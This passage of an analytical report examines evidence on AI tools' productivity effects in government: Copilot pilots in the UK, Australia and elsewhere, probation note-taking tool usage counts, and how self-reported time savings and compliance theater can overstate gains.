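| Danish workers (Humlum and Vestergaard) | About 3% saved, by workers' own estimate | – | Better, by users' own account | No effect above 2% |

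The review *AI and jobs*, by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, reports a similar decline across the wider literature. Productivity gains were 20% to 60% in controlled trials, 15% to 30% in field experiments, and generally lower still in studies of changes that researchers did not introduce. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

Two limits account for much of the decline. As in the invented benefits office, the task is only part of the job, and as in the Los Angeles pilot, staff use the tool for only part of the task. Together they mean that the share of a working week that a tool saves is roughly

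a × u × g

where a is the share of the week that the task takes up, u is the share of that work for which people use the tool, and g is the time it saves when they do. Suppose a caseworker spends 20% of the week on letters, uses the tool for half of them, and writes those 40% faster. The saving is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4% of the week. A controlled trial that tested only the letters would correctly report 40%. For the American support staff, chats were almost the whole job, so a was close to 1 and the gain per task was nearly the gain per job. Email took up about 29% of a 40-hour week in the Copilot experiment, and the average saving came to about 3% of the week.

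Even if the 3% time saving is real, it is hard to turn into more output. It amounts to an hour and a quarter a week, or about 15 minutes a day, probably scattered across several visits to the inbox. A caseworker whose next case needs two hours can't do much with that, although an office with many short cases might. The Danish workers' new checking tasks would also use up some of the time saved.

Accounting for quality can change the result in either direction. Lijo gives the example of two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft as it is and finishes in six. The second analyst looks better on time alone, but has passed both errors on to someone else. Lijo's remedy is to divide the time saved per task by the extra errors per task, which gives how long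 an error can take to deal with before the tool stops saving time overall. In the invented benefits office, the tool saved 20 minutes a claim and added three appeals per hundred claims, so it would save time as long as an appeal took less than about 11 hours of work. The example assumed that an appeal took eight hours.

Too much trust in a tool produces this kind of saving. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer rather than on people, telling it that the model drafting the briefs made errors at a tenth of the true rate. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. People may instead trust a tool too little. The Los Angeles caseworkers rejected much correct advice, which also lowers accuracy.

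The arithmetic shows that AI can have large effects on tasks and small effects on jobs, but the Danish figures would look much the same if workers had overestimated their savings. Data on output could separate the two explanations, because only real savings can raise output. The Copilot logs are good evidence that some savings are real, at least on email. AI agents that handle whole cases could raise a towards 1, as chats did for the support staff, and a gain on that scale would be much easier to detect in an office's records.

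## Government pilots that ask staff how much time they saved

Most governments that try an AI assistant hand out licences, wait a few months and ask staff how much time the tool saved, rather than running a trial like Colorado's or analysing logs as Microsoft did. Most of the figures that ministers quote come from these self-reported time savings, which nobody checks against timings or records.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

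The best-known figure, an average of 26 minutes saved per day, comes from the *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) by the Government Digital Service (GDS), which leads on shared technology for UK ministries. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, GDS gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Dillon and colleagues studied in 66 firms. Near the end, it asked them how much time Copilot saved on an average day, and 7,115 answered by choosing from bands that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS calculated the average from the midpoint of each band, counting the top one as 60 minutes. About 17% of respondents had noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving more than half an hour. The trial had no comparison group.

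Saving 26 minutes of a 7.4-hour working day is a saving of 5.9%. Over a working year of about 225 days, that comes to 13 days, which is the annual figure GDS gives. The UK government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, calls this "nearly 2 working weeks", but 13 working days are more than two and a half working weeks. The writer probably compared 13 days with the 14 in a calendar fortnight. The press release also says the saving would give 1,130 people a full year back, which matches 20,000 staff times 13 days, divided by a working year of 230 days.

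The conversion from minutes to staff has three terms:

staff equivalent = n × (m / 444) × φ

Here n is the number of people who save time, m is the minutes each saves per day, and φ is the share of those minutes that goes into work as useful as an average minute's work. With 20,000 people, 26 minutes and φ equal to 1, the result is 1,171. The government's figure of 1,130 is slightly lower because it uses 13 days instead of 13.5.

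The headline depends on φ being 1, an assumption the press release doesn't mention. A government could assign 1,130 new hires to the asylum backlog, but it can't do the same with a finance officer's spare 26 minutes, which come in pieces between meetings. The press release says the time is for "higher-value tasks", but GDS writes that it could not identify how staff spent it.

The value of n is also doubtful, although a minister called the methodology "robust" in a written statement to Parliament, *AI in Government* (2025). According to a note in the press release, the average covers the full cohort of 20,000, but nearly 13,000 of them didn't answer the survey. If only those who answered saved any time, and half of the time they saved went into useful work, the gain would be equivalent to about 210 staff. That is a pessimistic case, since many people who ignored the survey must have found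 Copilot useful, but the trial has no data that would rule it out.

### What the Department for Business and Trade found task by task

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), looked more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave out 1,000 licences from October to December 2024, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to staff it picked at random. In November it asked them to keep a diary for a week, recording for each use of Copilot how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without the tool. DBT received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%.

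The diaries also recorded whether people had used Copilot's output, and whether they would have done the task without a licence. If the answer to either question was no, DBT counted the time spent as a loss. Suppose an official spends 20 minutes making a picture for a newsletter with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand. The diary shows a saving of 100 minutes. If the newsletter would otherwise have had no picture, DBT changes that to a loss of 20 minutes.

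| Task | Uses in the diaries | Hours saved per use, before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Searching for information | 56 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 81 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
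| Asking simple questions | 124 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Writing an email | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summarising emails | 152 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.6 |

The average saving, weighted by how often each task came up, falls from about an hour per use to under half an hour. Averaged over the 300 people who kept diaries, the daily saving falls from nearly an hour to about 24 minutes. Most of the drop comes from work that nobody would have done without Copilot, such as extra rounds of brainstorming, which most pilots don't ask about. The adjusted figure is close to the 26 minutes from GDS, but GDS made no such adjustment, so the agreement doesn't confirm either number.

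DBT then watched 11 people do fictional tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
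| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The first two rows agree with the diaries. The Excel result contradicts them, since diary keepers thought Copilot saved them more than half an hour on data analysis. Copilot users finished their slides sooner, but the slides were far worse, which a question about time saved doesn't measure. DBT concluded that bias had only a small effect on its diary figures, which is generous given that the results for two of the four tasks went against the diaries. With two or three people in each group, though, the timings are weak evidence either way.

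DBT found no robust evidence that the time saved had led to higher productivity, and the six colleagues without licences whom it consulted hadn't noticed any improvement. The department says productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected little data on it, so these results don't show that Copilot is ineffective.

### Australia, Pennsylvania and Japan

Australia's figure of an hour a day also comes from staff estimates. The Digital Transformation Agency ran the whole-of-government trial of Copilot in the first half of 2024. It lists 5,765 licences in 56 agencies, fewer than the 7,600 staff in news reports. Staff nominated themselves, and about 800 answered the final survey. They estimated savings of 1.1 hours a day on summarising, 1.0 on first drafts and 0.8 on searching for information. The agency calls these figures a likely upper bound, because they are calculated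 as if staff do each task every day. Its averages for nine activities add up to 6.3 hours, most of a working day, so they can't all be true of the same person on the same day.

Pennsylvania reported the largest saving, an average of 95 minutes a day. That is more than a fifth of a working day and nearly four times the GDS figure. Over about a year, 175 state employees from 14 agencies used ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for organisations. Government Technology, a trade magazine, traces the 95 minutes to their exit surveys. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the participants were all volunteers, that they did not represent the state's workforce, and that 136 of them gave feedback. A later state announcement refers to 95 minutes saved per day "while using AI", which may mean only the days when people used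 it.

The number has spread more widely than its caveats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was still reporting it in August. In October, McCue (2026) repeated it on a university policy lab's website, in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use*, without mentioning that the participants were volunteers.

Japan supplies the most recent evidence. Its Digital Agency announced in *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), a progress report, that about 180,000 officials would try Gennai, the government's own generative AI service, from May 2026. A survey in August and September drew 6,439 replies. The online newspaper 日本時事新聞, in *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足* (2026), explains how the agency got its headline of 1.83 hours saved per week, or about 22 minutes a day. The agency put the question only to the 3,078 people who used Gennai at least weekly. Their answers,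 which the agency converted at the midpoint of each band, were:

| Change in weekly working time | Share of weekly users | Hours the agency counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours less or more | 3.2% | 10 |
| 5 to 10 hours less | 5.2% | 7.5 |
| 3 to 5 hours less | 10.9% | 4 |
| 1 to 3 hours less | 35.1% | 2 |
| Almost no change, or don't know | 44.8% | 0 |
| More time | 0.7% | −2 or −3 |

The top two rows account for 8% of the users and nearly 40% of the total time saved. If the 3,361 respondents who used Gennai rarely or never saved nothing, the average for all respondents falls to about 52 minutes a week, or 10 a day. Even that may overstate the benefit, since most of the 180,000 officials aren't in the survey.

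Gennai had much better models in 2026 than Copilot did in 2024, but its users reported saving about as much time. The two surveys differ too much for this to prove that better models bring no extra gain. The savings may be similar because officials use both tools for the same few tasks. The Digital Agency plans a second survey around January 2027, after its staff have had several months with AI agents.

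### The one pilot with a large comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of Britain's benefits, tried to estimate what would have happened without Copilot. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers October 2024 to March 2025, when 3,549 head-office staff had licences. They had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues. In February 2025 the department surveyed all of them, and 1,716 answered. In March it surveyed 9,300 people without licences, chosen to match the users' business areas and grades, and 2,535 answered.

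Frontline staff in Jobcentres did not get licences, so the results are weak evidence about casework. But the government's press release quotes a DWP work coach (a Jobcentre adviser) who was "involved" in the trial, helping a customer with social media posts, and neither document explains the discrepancy.

Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails. DWP then used regression to estimate the difference between users and non-users who were alike in chosen characteristics. Before any adjustment, users reported spending 10 minutes less than non-users. The difference was 11 minutes after adjusting for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health, and 19 minutes after also adjusting for interest in AI. The department's summary gives the 19-minute figure.

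Adjusting for one question about attitudes to AI nearly doubled the estimated time saving, though most people would expect an adjustment for enthusiasm to shrink it. DWP's explanation, which could be right, is that people who are keen on AI spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they like to experiment, so a raw comparison hides part of the time Copilot saves them. The confidence interval of 17 to 22 minutes reflects only the chance involved in who answered, and leaves out the much larger uncertainty about which adjustments are correct.

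The 19 minutes a day is the average estimated saving across eight tasks, although the summary's wording suggests that it is the total. The estimates run from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for information searches and add up to 155 minutes. That would be 35% of the working day, yet only 30% of users claimed to save even one hour. One explanation is that the tasks overlap, so that someone who searches for a document and then summarises it counts the same half hour twice. The regression is therefore reasonable evidence that users spent less time on routine tasks than similar colleagues did, but poor evidence of how much less. Multiplying the 19 minutes by a number of staff would not give a reliable estimate of the total time saved.

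| Pilot | Tool and period | Who answered | Comparison group | Headline saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDS, UK | Copilot, late 2024 | 7,115 of 20,000 | None | 26 minutes a day |
| DBT, UK | Copilot, late 2024 | 300 of 1,000 | 5 people in timed tasks | From −0.6 to 1.3 hours per use |
| DWP, UK | Copilot, October 2024 to March 2025 | 1,716 of 3,549 | 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day, averaged over eight tasks |
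| Australia | Copilot, first half of 2024 | About 800 of 5,765 | None | About an hour a day on some tasks |
| Pennsylvania | ChatGPT Enterprise, for a year to early 2025 | 136 of 175 | None | 95 minutes a day |
| Japan | Gennai, August to September 2026 | 6,439, of whom 3,078 gave times | None | 1.83 hours a week |

### Why the answers tend to run high

People who ask for a tool have usually thought of a use for it, so volunteers gain more than the next thousand licence holders would. DWP measured how strongly having a licence was associated with various characteristics, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). The score was 0.48 for initial interest in Copilot and 0.11 for grade. In Australia, volunteering skewed the mix of jobs. IT staff were 5% of the workforce but 22% of those who answered the final survey, and they reported some of the largest savings. Service delivery staff,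 who do much of the work with the public, were 25.5% of the workforce but 4% of respondents. The DWP regression adjusts for interest in AI, the largest difference DWP could measure between staff with and without licences, but it can't adjust for an unusually supportive manager or a person's general drive.

Without a baseline, a department has to rely on people's memory of what things were like before. In February, DWP asked users how interested they had been when they first heard about Copilot, months earlier. Someone who has come to depend on the tool may remember being keener than they were, a problem DWP acknowledges. The regression doesn't fix this and may make it worse, because adjusting for interest in AI is what raised the estimate from 11 minutes to 19. The last month of GDS's trial ran into Christmas, and without figures from an ordinary month before the trial, GDS couldn't separate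 the effect of Copilot from the effect of a quieter period.

A low response rate matters when the people who reply differ from those who don't. About a fifth of licence holders in the GDS trial had not used Copilot in the previous 30 days, but only 2% of survey respondents said they didn't use it. DBT's random licences should have protected it from this bias. However, people with random licences supplied only 18% of the diaries, which means that roughly 18% of these people returned a usable diary, against about 35% of the volunteers. DBT didn't reweight the results because it found both groups equally satisfied, but the random group had shrunk to about 54 people, probably the most interested ones. The DWP regression doesn't solve this problem either, because users were nearly twice as likely as non-users to answer, and the department can't adjust for the opinions of people who didn't reply.

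Recall is hard even for honest and careful people. They have to remember how long a task took and then imagine doing it without the tool, a comparison that METR's developers got wrong by some forty percentage points. DBT had to remove some diary entries because people had lumped several tasks together or entered minutes instead of hours. Large daily savings also seem unlikely from its logs, which recorded an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per user per working day. For such a user to save 26 minutes a day, each action would have to save 23 minutes, which is plausible for summarizing a long meeting but hard to believe for an email. DWP's design makes recall easier because users only had to report how long they spent on a task, not imagine doing it without Copilot, but both users and non-users were still guessing.

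The last problem is that people tend to give agreeable answers, especially when they have something to lose. DWP surveyed its Copilot users in the second half of February, and their licences were due to run out at the end of March. In the same questionnaire, 77% said they were extremely interested in an extension. Anyone who wanted to keep Copilot had a reason to report that it saved time. Staff without a licence had no such reason, so comparing the two groups doesn't remove this bias.

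The survey form can also bias the answers. GDS offered no option for losing time, so someone whom Copilot slowed down by ten minutes could only tick "none or less than 5 minutes". This probably made little difference, since few people reported losing time in surveys that offered the option (0.7% in Japan and up to 7% in Australia, depending on the task). Counting every saving above an hour as exactly an hour lowered the GDS average, and many of the users were beginners who might have saved more with practice. But on balance these biases seem likely to inflate the figures, and GDS's method did not guard against any of them.

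### Feeling more productive

The Alan Turing Institute survey by Esnaashari and colleagues avoids one of these biases, because its 3,362 respondents weren't trying to keep a licence. About 80% of those who used AI felt more productive, and about 30% said more was now expected of them.

An agree-or-disagree question measures the direction of an effect but not its size. Someone who saves two minutes a day and someone who saves two hours would both agree that a tool saves them time. In the researchers' earlier UK survey, in 2023, more than 70% of users already felt more productive. The tools improved a great deal over the next year and a half, but that share changed only a little.

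The 30% also needs care because it averages results from very different places. More than half of South African users said that AI had raised expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in the UK, the US and the EU. South Africans made up a quarter of the sample, and Esnaashari and colleagues did not weight the results by the size of each country's workforce. Without the South Africans, the figure would have been under 20%. A third of the respondents worked in education and a fifth in healthcare, which means few of them did casework.

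Esnaashari and colleagues worry that higher demands are absorbing the time AI saves. That would benefit the agency, which would get more work done in the time saved, but it would be bad for staff and perhaps, in the long run, for quality. One respondent to the Gennai survey complained that colleagues who can't or won't use AI were passing their work to those who can. The low figures for the UK, the US and the EU may have a simpler explanation, that most managers hadn't noticed any spare time to fill. In early 2025, only 36% of UK respondents said their organisation had adopted AI, though 55% used generative AI at work themselves.

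### What staff surveys are good for

Self-reports take little time or money to collect. Japan's Digital Agency reached 6,439 officials in four weeks with a 22-question web form. The Colorado trial needed custom software and weeks of expert time to test one step in one process. No government has the resources to study every use of a general office assistant that way.

Surveys are also better at comparing tasks than at measuring any one of them. If an enthusiast exaggerates every saving by half, the order of the tasks stays the same. GDS, DBT and the Australian trial all found large savings on drafting and small ones on scheduling or routine messages. DWP partly differed, with a large saving on emails and its smallest on meeting summaries, so the ranking isn't certain. It is still good enough for choosing two or three tasks to time. DBT's Excel test shows why timing them matters, since data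 analysis was among the tasks on which its staff thought they saved a good deal of time.

Staff can explain things that logs don't record. The most common reason Japanese officials gave for not using Gennai, chosen by 1,166 of them, was that they didn't know how. Another 994 were already using a different AI service. An agency would respond to those two groups differently. In Australia, staff said they read through whole documents to look for invented facts, which explains why a faster first draft did not always help them finish sooner.

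Job satisfaction also matters in itself. After all its adjustments, DWP estimated that Copilot users' job satisfaction was 0.56 points higher than that of similar non-users on a seven-point scale. Allowing for interest in AI lowered the estimate only moderately, from 0.67 to 0.58. Volunteers who want to keep a licence may also overstate their satisfaction. But an agency could reasonably pay for licences to make staff happier, provided it gives that as the reason, not time saved.

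For some people, the benefit is hard to express in minutes. DBT found that neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot. One official with a hearing disability said they used to have to concentrate fully throughout meetings. With Copilot taking notes, they could relax enough to take a sip of water without worrying about missing something.

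## Usage and service records from deployed tools

Once an agency has given a tool to all its staff, it no longer has to rely on surveys like the one behind the estimate of 26 minutes saved a day. The software logs every use, and the service records the agency already keeps show how many cases staff handle and how well. The logs show whether staff keep using the tool, and use can decline, as it did during a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot, but only the service records can show a realized saving.

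The main British case is Justice Transcribe, an AI tool that transcribes and summarizes probation officers' meetings in England and Wales. The officers supervise people who have left prison or are serving sentences in the community. They judge how much harm these people might do and write up each meeting with them.

### Meetings multiplied by ten minutes

The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) gave the first figures in February, when officers had used Justice Transcribe to summarize over 150,000 meetings since 7 October 2025. The ministry multiplied this by 10 minutes per meeting and got 25,000 hours. In August it repeated the calculation with 1.2 million meetings and got 200,000 hours. The latest count, on the ministry's web page about its AI projects, *AI Action Plan Explorer*, is 1.5 million meetings by 14 September.

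| Counted up to | Meetings summarized | Hours, at 10 minutes each | Meetings per week since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | 150,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 June | 800,000 | 133,000 | 41,000 |
| 29 July | 1,200,000 | 200,000 | 49,000 |
| 14 September | 1,500,000 | 250,000 (not a ministry figure) | 45,000 |

The count of hours saved can only rise, because it adds ten minutes for every meeting, whatever happened in it. It would grow even if officers spent longer correcting summaries than they used to spend writing notes. It also would not reflect an improvement, such as a better model that doubled the time saved per meeting.

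The ten minutes is a "broad operational assumption" made by a team in HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), the agency that runs probation. The ministry calls the resulting figure "an illustrative estimate only" and warns that it doesn't "account for variation in meeting length, meeting type, user practice or summary quality". The ministry has cited the savings without this warning. In its *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI*, the Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, describes the tool as "saving 25,000 hours of time". By the summer, according to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribe data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*, the ministry was telling Parliament that the tool had saved around 130,000 hours, though this time it mentioned the ten minutes.

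The assumption might be about right. The Ministry of Justice's *Speech AI*, a page on the pilot in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales, reports a 75% reduction in note-taking time. If both the assumption and this figure hold, an officer used to spend about 13 minutes on notes for each meeting, which is believable. But the page doesn't explain how the reduction was measured.

The last column of the table is more useful than the hours. Weekly use rose about fivefold with the national rollout and then stayed between 41,000 and 49,000 meetings through the summer, or around four per week for each of the more than 12,000 officers on the system. So staff took up the tool and kept using it, which many pilots never achieve. By June, officers had left over 63,000 ratings in the app, about one for every 13 meetings. The average was 4.7 out of 5, though the Ministry of Justice notes that the ratings were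 voluntary and don't represent all users.

### The estimate of 450,000 hours a year

The ministry tested the tool in a pilot in 2025, then gave it to all probation officers in February and March 2026. In October 2026 the National Audit Office (NAO) published *Productivity improvement*, a case study of how the ministry chose, tested and introduced the tool. *England*, a Scottish Legal News article on the case study, gives the study's headline estimate as 450,000 staff hours a year. Staff reported spending less time on notes, keeping better records and engaging more effectively with the people they supervise.

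The ministry had already published the 450,000-hour figure in June, as a forecast of the time saved by staff who manage sentences. It comes from a model that makes assumptions about how many officers adopt the tool, how much time it saves per meeting, and how many meetings there are in a year. The ministry says the figure is not a measure of observed time saved. If the tool saves ten minutes a meeting, saving 450,000 hours would take 2.7 million meetings a year, or about 52,000 a week, not far above the summer's pace. The forecast could therefore soon appear to come true through use alone, without anyone having measured the time saved.

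The NAO's endorsement is also narrower than its reputation suggests. The case study gives other managers practical lessons, such as involving frontline staff early. It is not one of the NAO's value-for-money reports, in which auditors judge whether spending was worthwhile.

If the forecast is right and every saved hour goes into useful work, 450,000 hours would equal about 270 full-time staff, at about 1,665 working hours a year. According to the NAO's 2025 value-for-money report, *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service*, HMPPS estimated that managing sentences would require about 15,000 full-time staff in 2026-27 and that it would be 3,150 short. The tool would therefore fill under a tenth of the shortfall and reduce the total workload by 1.8%. HMPPS aims to cut practitioners' workload by 25% by 2027, so it must be relying on much more than note-taking.

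### Records that could show a realized saving

If officers really have more time, their workloads, the service's record of meeting its targets, or the quality of their risk assessments should eventually improve. All three were problems before the rollout.

| Record | Before the national rollout | Most recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average workload of qualified probation officers | 118% of capacity in 2024-25 | No later national figure in these sources |
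| National targets met | 7 of 27 in the year to March 2025 | 8 of 26 in the year to March 2026 |
| Cases in which staff adequately assessed the risk of harm | 28% in 2024 | Fewer than 40% in the North West, under a new inspection method |

Caseload per officer is easy to get wrong. In March 2025 the service supervised about 241,500 people and had 5,636 qualified probation officers, or 43 people per officer. That overstates the load, because less qualified staff supervise many of the lower-risk people. A regional inspection by HM Inspectorate of Probation found about 27,680 people and 2,059 staff in the North West, or 13 people per employee, but that ratio counts everyone on the payroll. The 118% figure is the better baseline because it compares the work officers have with the time they have to do it.

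The targets mostly measure timeliness and completion, such as whether people finish their unpaid work within a year. The official statistics, *Community Performance Annual, update to March 2026* (2026), cover a year that was almost over when most officers got the tool, so the result of eight targets out of 26 is effectively a second baseline. Figures for the first full year with the tool are due in July 2027. The share of parole reports completed on time is worth watching, because officers could use time saved on note-taking to write them. The share was 81.5%, against a goal of 90%.

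The same statistics show roughly how much targets move without the tool. The share of high-need prisoners who had a sentence plan before release rose 13.2 percentage points in the year to March 2026, more than any other measure.

Inspectors' judgements matter most, because someone can die if an officer misjudges a dangerous person. They are also relevant to the tool's errors, since a summary that leaves out a threat, or attributes it to the wrong person, goes into the file that the next officer reads. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* highlights research on similar tools in social work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The research found that these tools create new ways for official records to misrepresent people, and that social workers differed widely in how reliable they thought the tools were. Global Government Forum's *Transcribing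 trust* adds that errors in a summary can be harder to notice than errors in a transcript.

A saving of 1.8% is probably too small to find in any national record, but records closer to the task would be more sensitive. For instance, the case management system that supplies the official statistics could show how many hours pass between a meeting and its entry in the file. One officer in the pilot had ten appointments in a day and, for the first time, finished all the notes before going home at 8pm. If that is typical, far more entries should now be dated the same day as the meeting.

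### Disability claims, consultations and fraud checks

In December 2021, the US Department of Veterans Affairs began automating part of its work on disability claims for high blood pressure. The software collects blood pressure readings from the veteran's medical records, and an employee makes the decision. The department reported in 2022 that it had decided some of these claims in as little as two days, compared with an average of more than 100 days.

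Waiting time is a better measure than staff minutes because it affects veterans directly. But the comparison is between the fastest automated claims and the average of all the others. Claims move quickly when the readings are already on file and no medical examination is needed, and such claims would have been among the quicker ones without the software. A two-day decision may also be wrong. To judge accuracy, the department would have to compare errors and appeals in similar claims decided with and without the software.

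From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system decide by itself that people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these decisions and found that 93% were wrong. While the system ran, a count of completed fraud decisions would have made it look very successful, even though people who had done nothing wrong were paying penalties. The system followed programmed rules and did not use a modern language model, but counts of work completed by language-model tools have the same weakness, because they don't show whether the work was correct.

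British officials use an AI tool called Consult to sort replies to public consultations by theme. The government reported in 2025 that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking. If that was their total time, they had less than two seconds per response and could only have checked a sample. Consult still almost certainly saved time, since reading 50,000 responses would take a person over 800 hours even at one minute each.

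Errors are harder to define here, since two careful readers often put the same reply under different themes. In an earlier trial on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, officials checked how the tool had sorted the responses and found that the differences hardly affected which themes were most common. That test is reasonable if ministers want to know what most people think, but weak if a single reply explains why a proposed rule would be unlawful, because losing that reply would not change the ranking. The government's estimate that Consult could save 75,000 days of analysis a year is also a forecast based on volume, like the 450,000 hours in probation.

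### When staffing, demand and rules change too

Before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret in probation because almost everything else is changing too. HMPPS planned to take on 1,300 trainees in 2025-26. New sentencing law and early releases from prison are altering who is on probation, and the government has promised the service another £700 million. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) also mentions new assessment and case management systems. If workload falls in 2027, any of these changes could be part of the reason.

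The changes also went in opposite directions in different regions. In South Central, HM Inspectorate of Probation found more staff and fewer cases than in 2023. In London, it found that early releases and the new law had raised demand. A before-and-after comparison would probably overstate the tool's benefit in South Central and make it look useless in London, even if it saved officers the same ten minutes in both places.

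A rule change can distort a record without changing anyone's work. Since April 2025, officers have stopped routine contact with eligible low-risk people after 16 weeks, and some of those people no longer count towards some targets. For example, an invented region has 60 low-risk cases and 40 high-risk ones. Its officers meet a deadline in 90% of the low-risk cases and 50% of the high-risk ones, or 74% overall. If half of the low-risk cases then drop out of the count, the overall rate falls to 47 cases out of 70, or 67%. The region appears to have got seven points worse, although no officer did anything differently.

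The inspectors also changed their method in October 2025, when they paused their usual programme and began to inspect only how well officers protect the public, without giving regions an overall rating. A rise from 28% of cases in 2024 to under 40% in the North West is therefore not reliable evidence of progress, let alone of an effect of the tool. In South Central, the first region they visited, just over a third of cases met the standard for assessing risk, and that fieldwork began months before the national rollout.

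Two of the regions inspectors visited offer a rough check on whether Justice Transcribe explains the improvement. The Kent, Surrey and Sussex region took part in the 2025 pilot, and the East of England is not on the ministry's list of pilot areas. Both scored better for keeping people safe than at their previous inspections. Inspectors attributed such gains mainly to leaders who had made public protection a priority, and *Dynamic Inspection of Public Protection in Yorkshire and the Humber* again credited strategic action on earlier findings. If inspectors had visited only the pilot region, its improvement would have been easy to mistake for an effect of the tool.

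It is just as easy to miss a real saving. If demand rose by 5% while the tool saved 2%, officers would be busier than before but less busy than without the tool. The ministry can no longer observe how busy they would have been without it, because it gave the tool to every region within about two months. If some regions had waited a year, their records would have provided a comparison.

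## How agencies can report progress without improving the work

The Ministry of Justice can count the meetings that probation officers summarize with Justice Transcribe, but it has no comparison group to show whether probation has improved. Many agencies are in the same position, and their funders often ask only for the count. Compliance theater is activity that satisfies a demand to show progress without improving the work, such as issuing licences, filing forms or counting use. An agency can engage in compliance theater while reporting every figure correctly, and its managers can believe that the figures show improvement.

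### Why organizations adopt things that don't change their work

The sociological theory behind the idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which distinguished an organization's formal structure, meaning its departments, official goals and written procedures, from its staff's daily work. Earlier theorists had assumed that organizations adopt a formal structure because it coordinates the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that many adopt one to meet legal, professional or public expectations. Meeting these expectations brings an organization legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structure helps anyone do their job.

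They called the shared expectations "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether they are true in a particular case. They counted technologies among these myths. A hospital that buys prestigious equipment looks modern and protects itself against claims of negligence, even if the benefit to patients doesn't justify the cost.

Following the accepted pattern can interfere with the work, so organizations let their actual work differ from it. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Managers leave the details to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. As Meyer and Rowan wrote, "Schools produce students, not learning." Inspections continue, but they become ceremonial and rarely find anything.

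If Meyer and Rowan are right, theater should be most common where output is hardest to judge. A car, for example, is much easier to inspect than a high school graduate. A benefits office, whose decisions a tribunal can overturn, should have less room for theater than a ministry's policy team, whose advice is harder to judge. Meyer and Rowan supported their theory with examples but did not test it, so it explains how theater can arise but doesn't show how common it is.

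*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) applies similar reasoning to poor countries that spend years on reform without getting better at running services. It describes "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government copies the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere. In the Solomon Islands, foreign donors paid millions of dollars for a modern courthouse. The courts used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew.

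Their Indian example is closer to a large AI programme, because much of the spending did what it was supposed to do. A 1996 survey found 48% of teachers absent from rural schools in several states. From 2001 the government spent heavily on buildings, training and extra teachers, and enrolment rose. When researchers went back in 2008, many schools were in better condition, but a preliminary count again put teacher absence at 48%. National tests found no systematic improvement in children's reading or arithmetic.

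Pritchett and colleagues blame incentives, because a ministry that donors reward for adopting the accepted form has little reason to try something untested that might work better. They chose these cases to illustrate failure, and American and British agencies are far more capable than the governments they studied. But the same incentive exists wherever a funder can see the form but not easily the results. A department with an AI strategy, a chief AI officer and a training programme has the form of an organization that uses AI well.

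### What happens to a number under pressure

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe how a measure can stop being useful. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on monetary policy that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Suppose that, in the first months of a pilot, staff open an AI assistant mostly when it helps them. Weekly use is then a reasonable guide to usefulness. If the department sets a target of 80% weekly use, managers send reminders, and staff open the tool on Friday to ask it something trivial. Use rises but is no longer a good guide to whether the tool helps.

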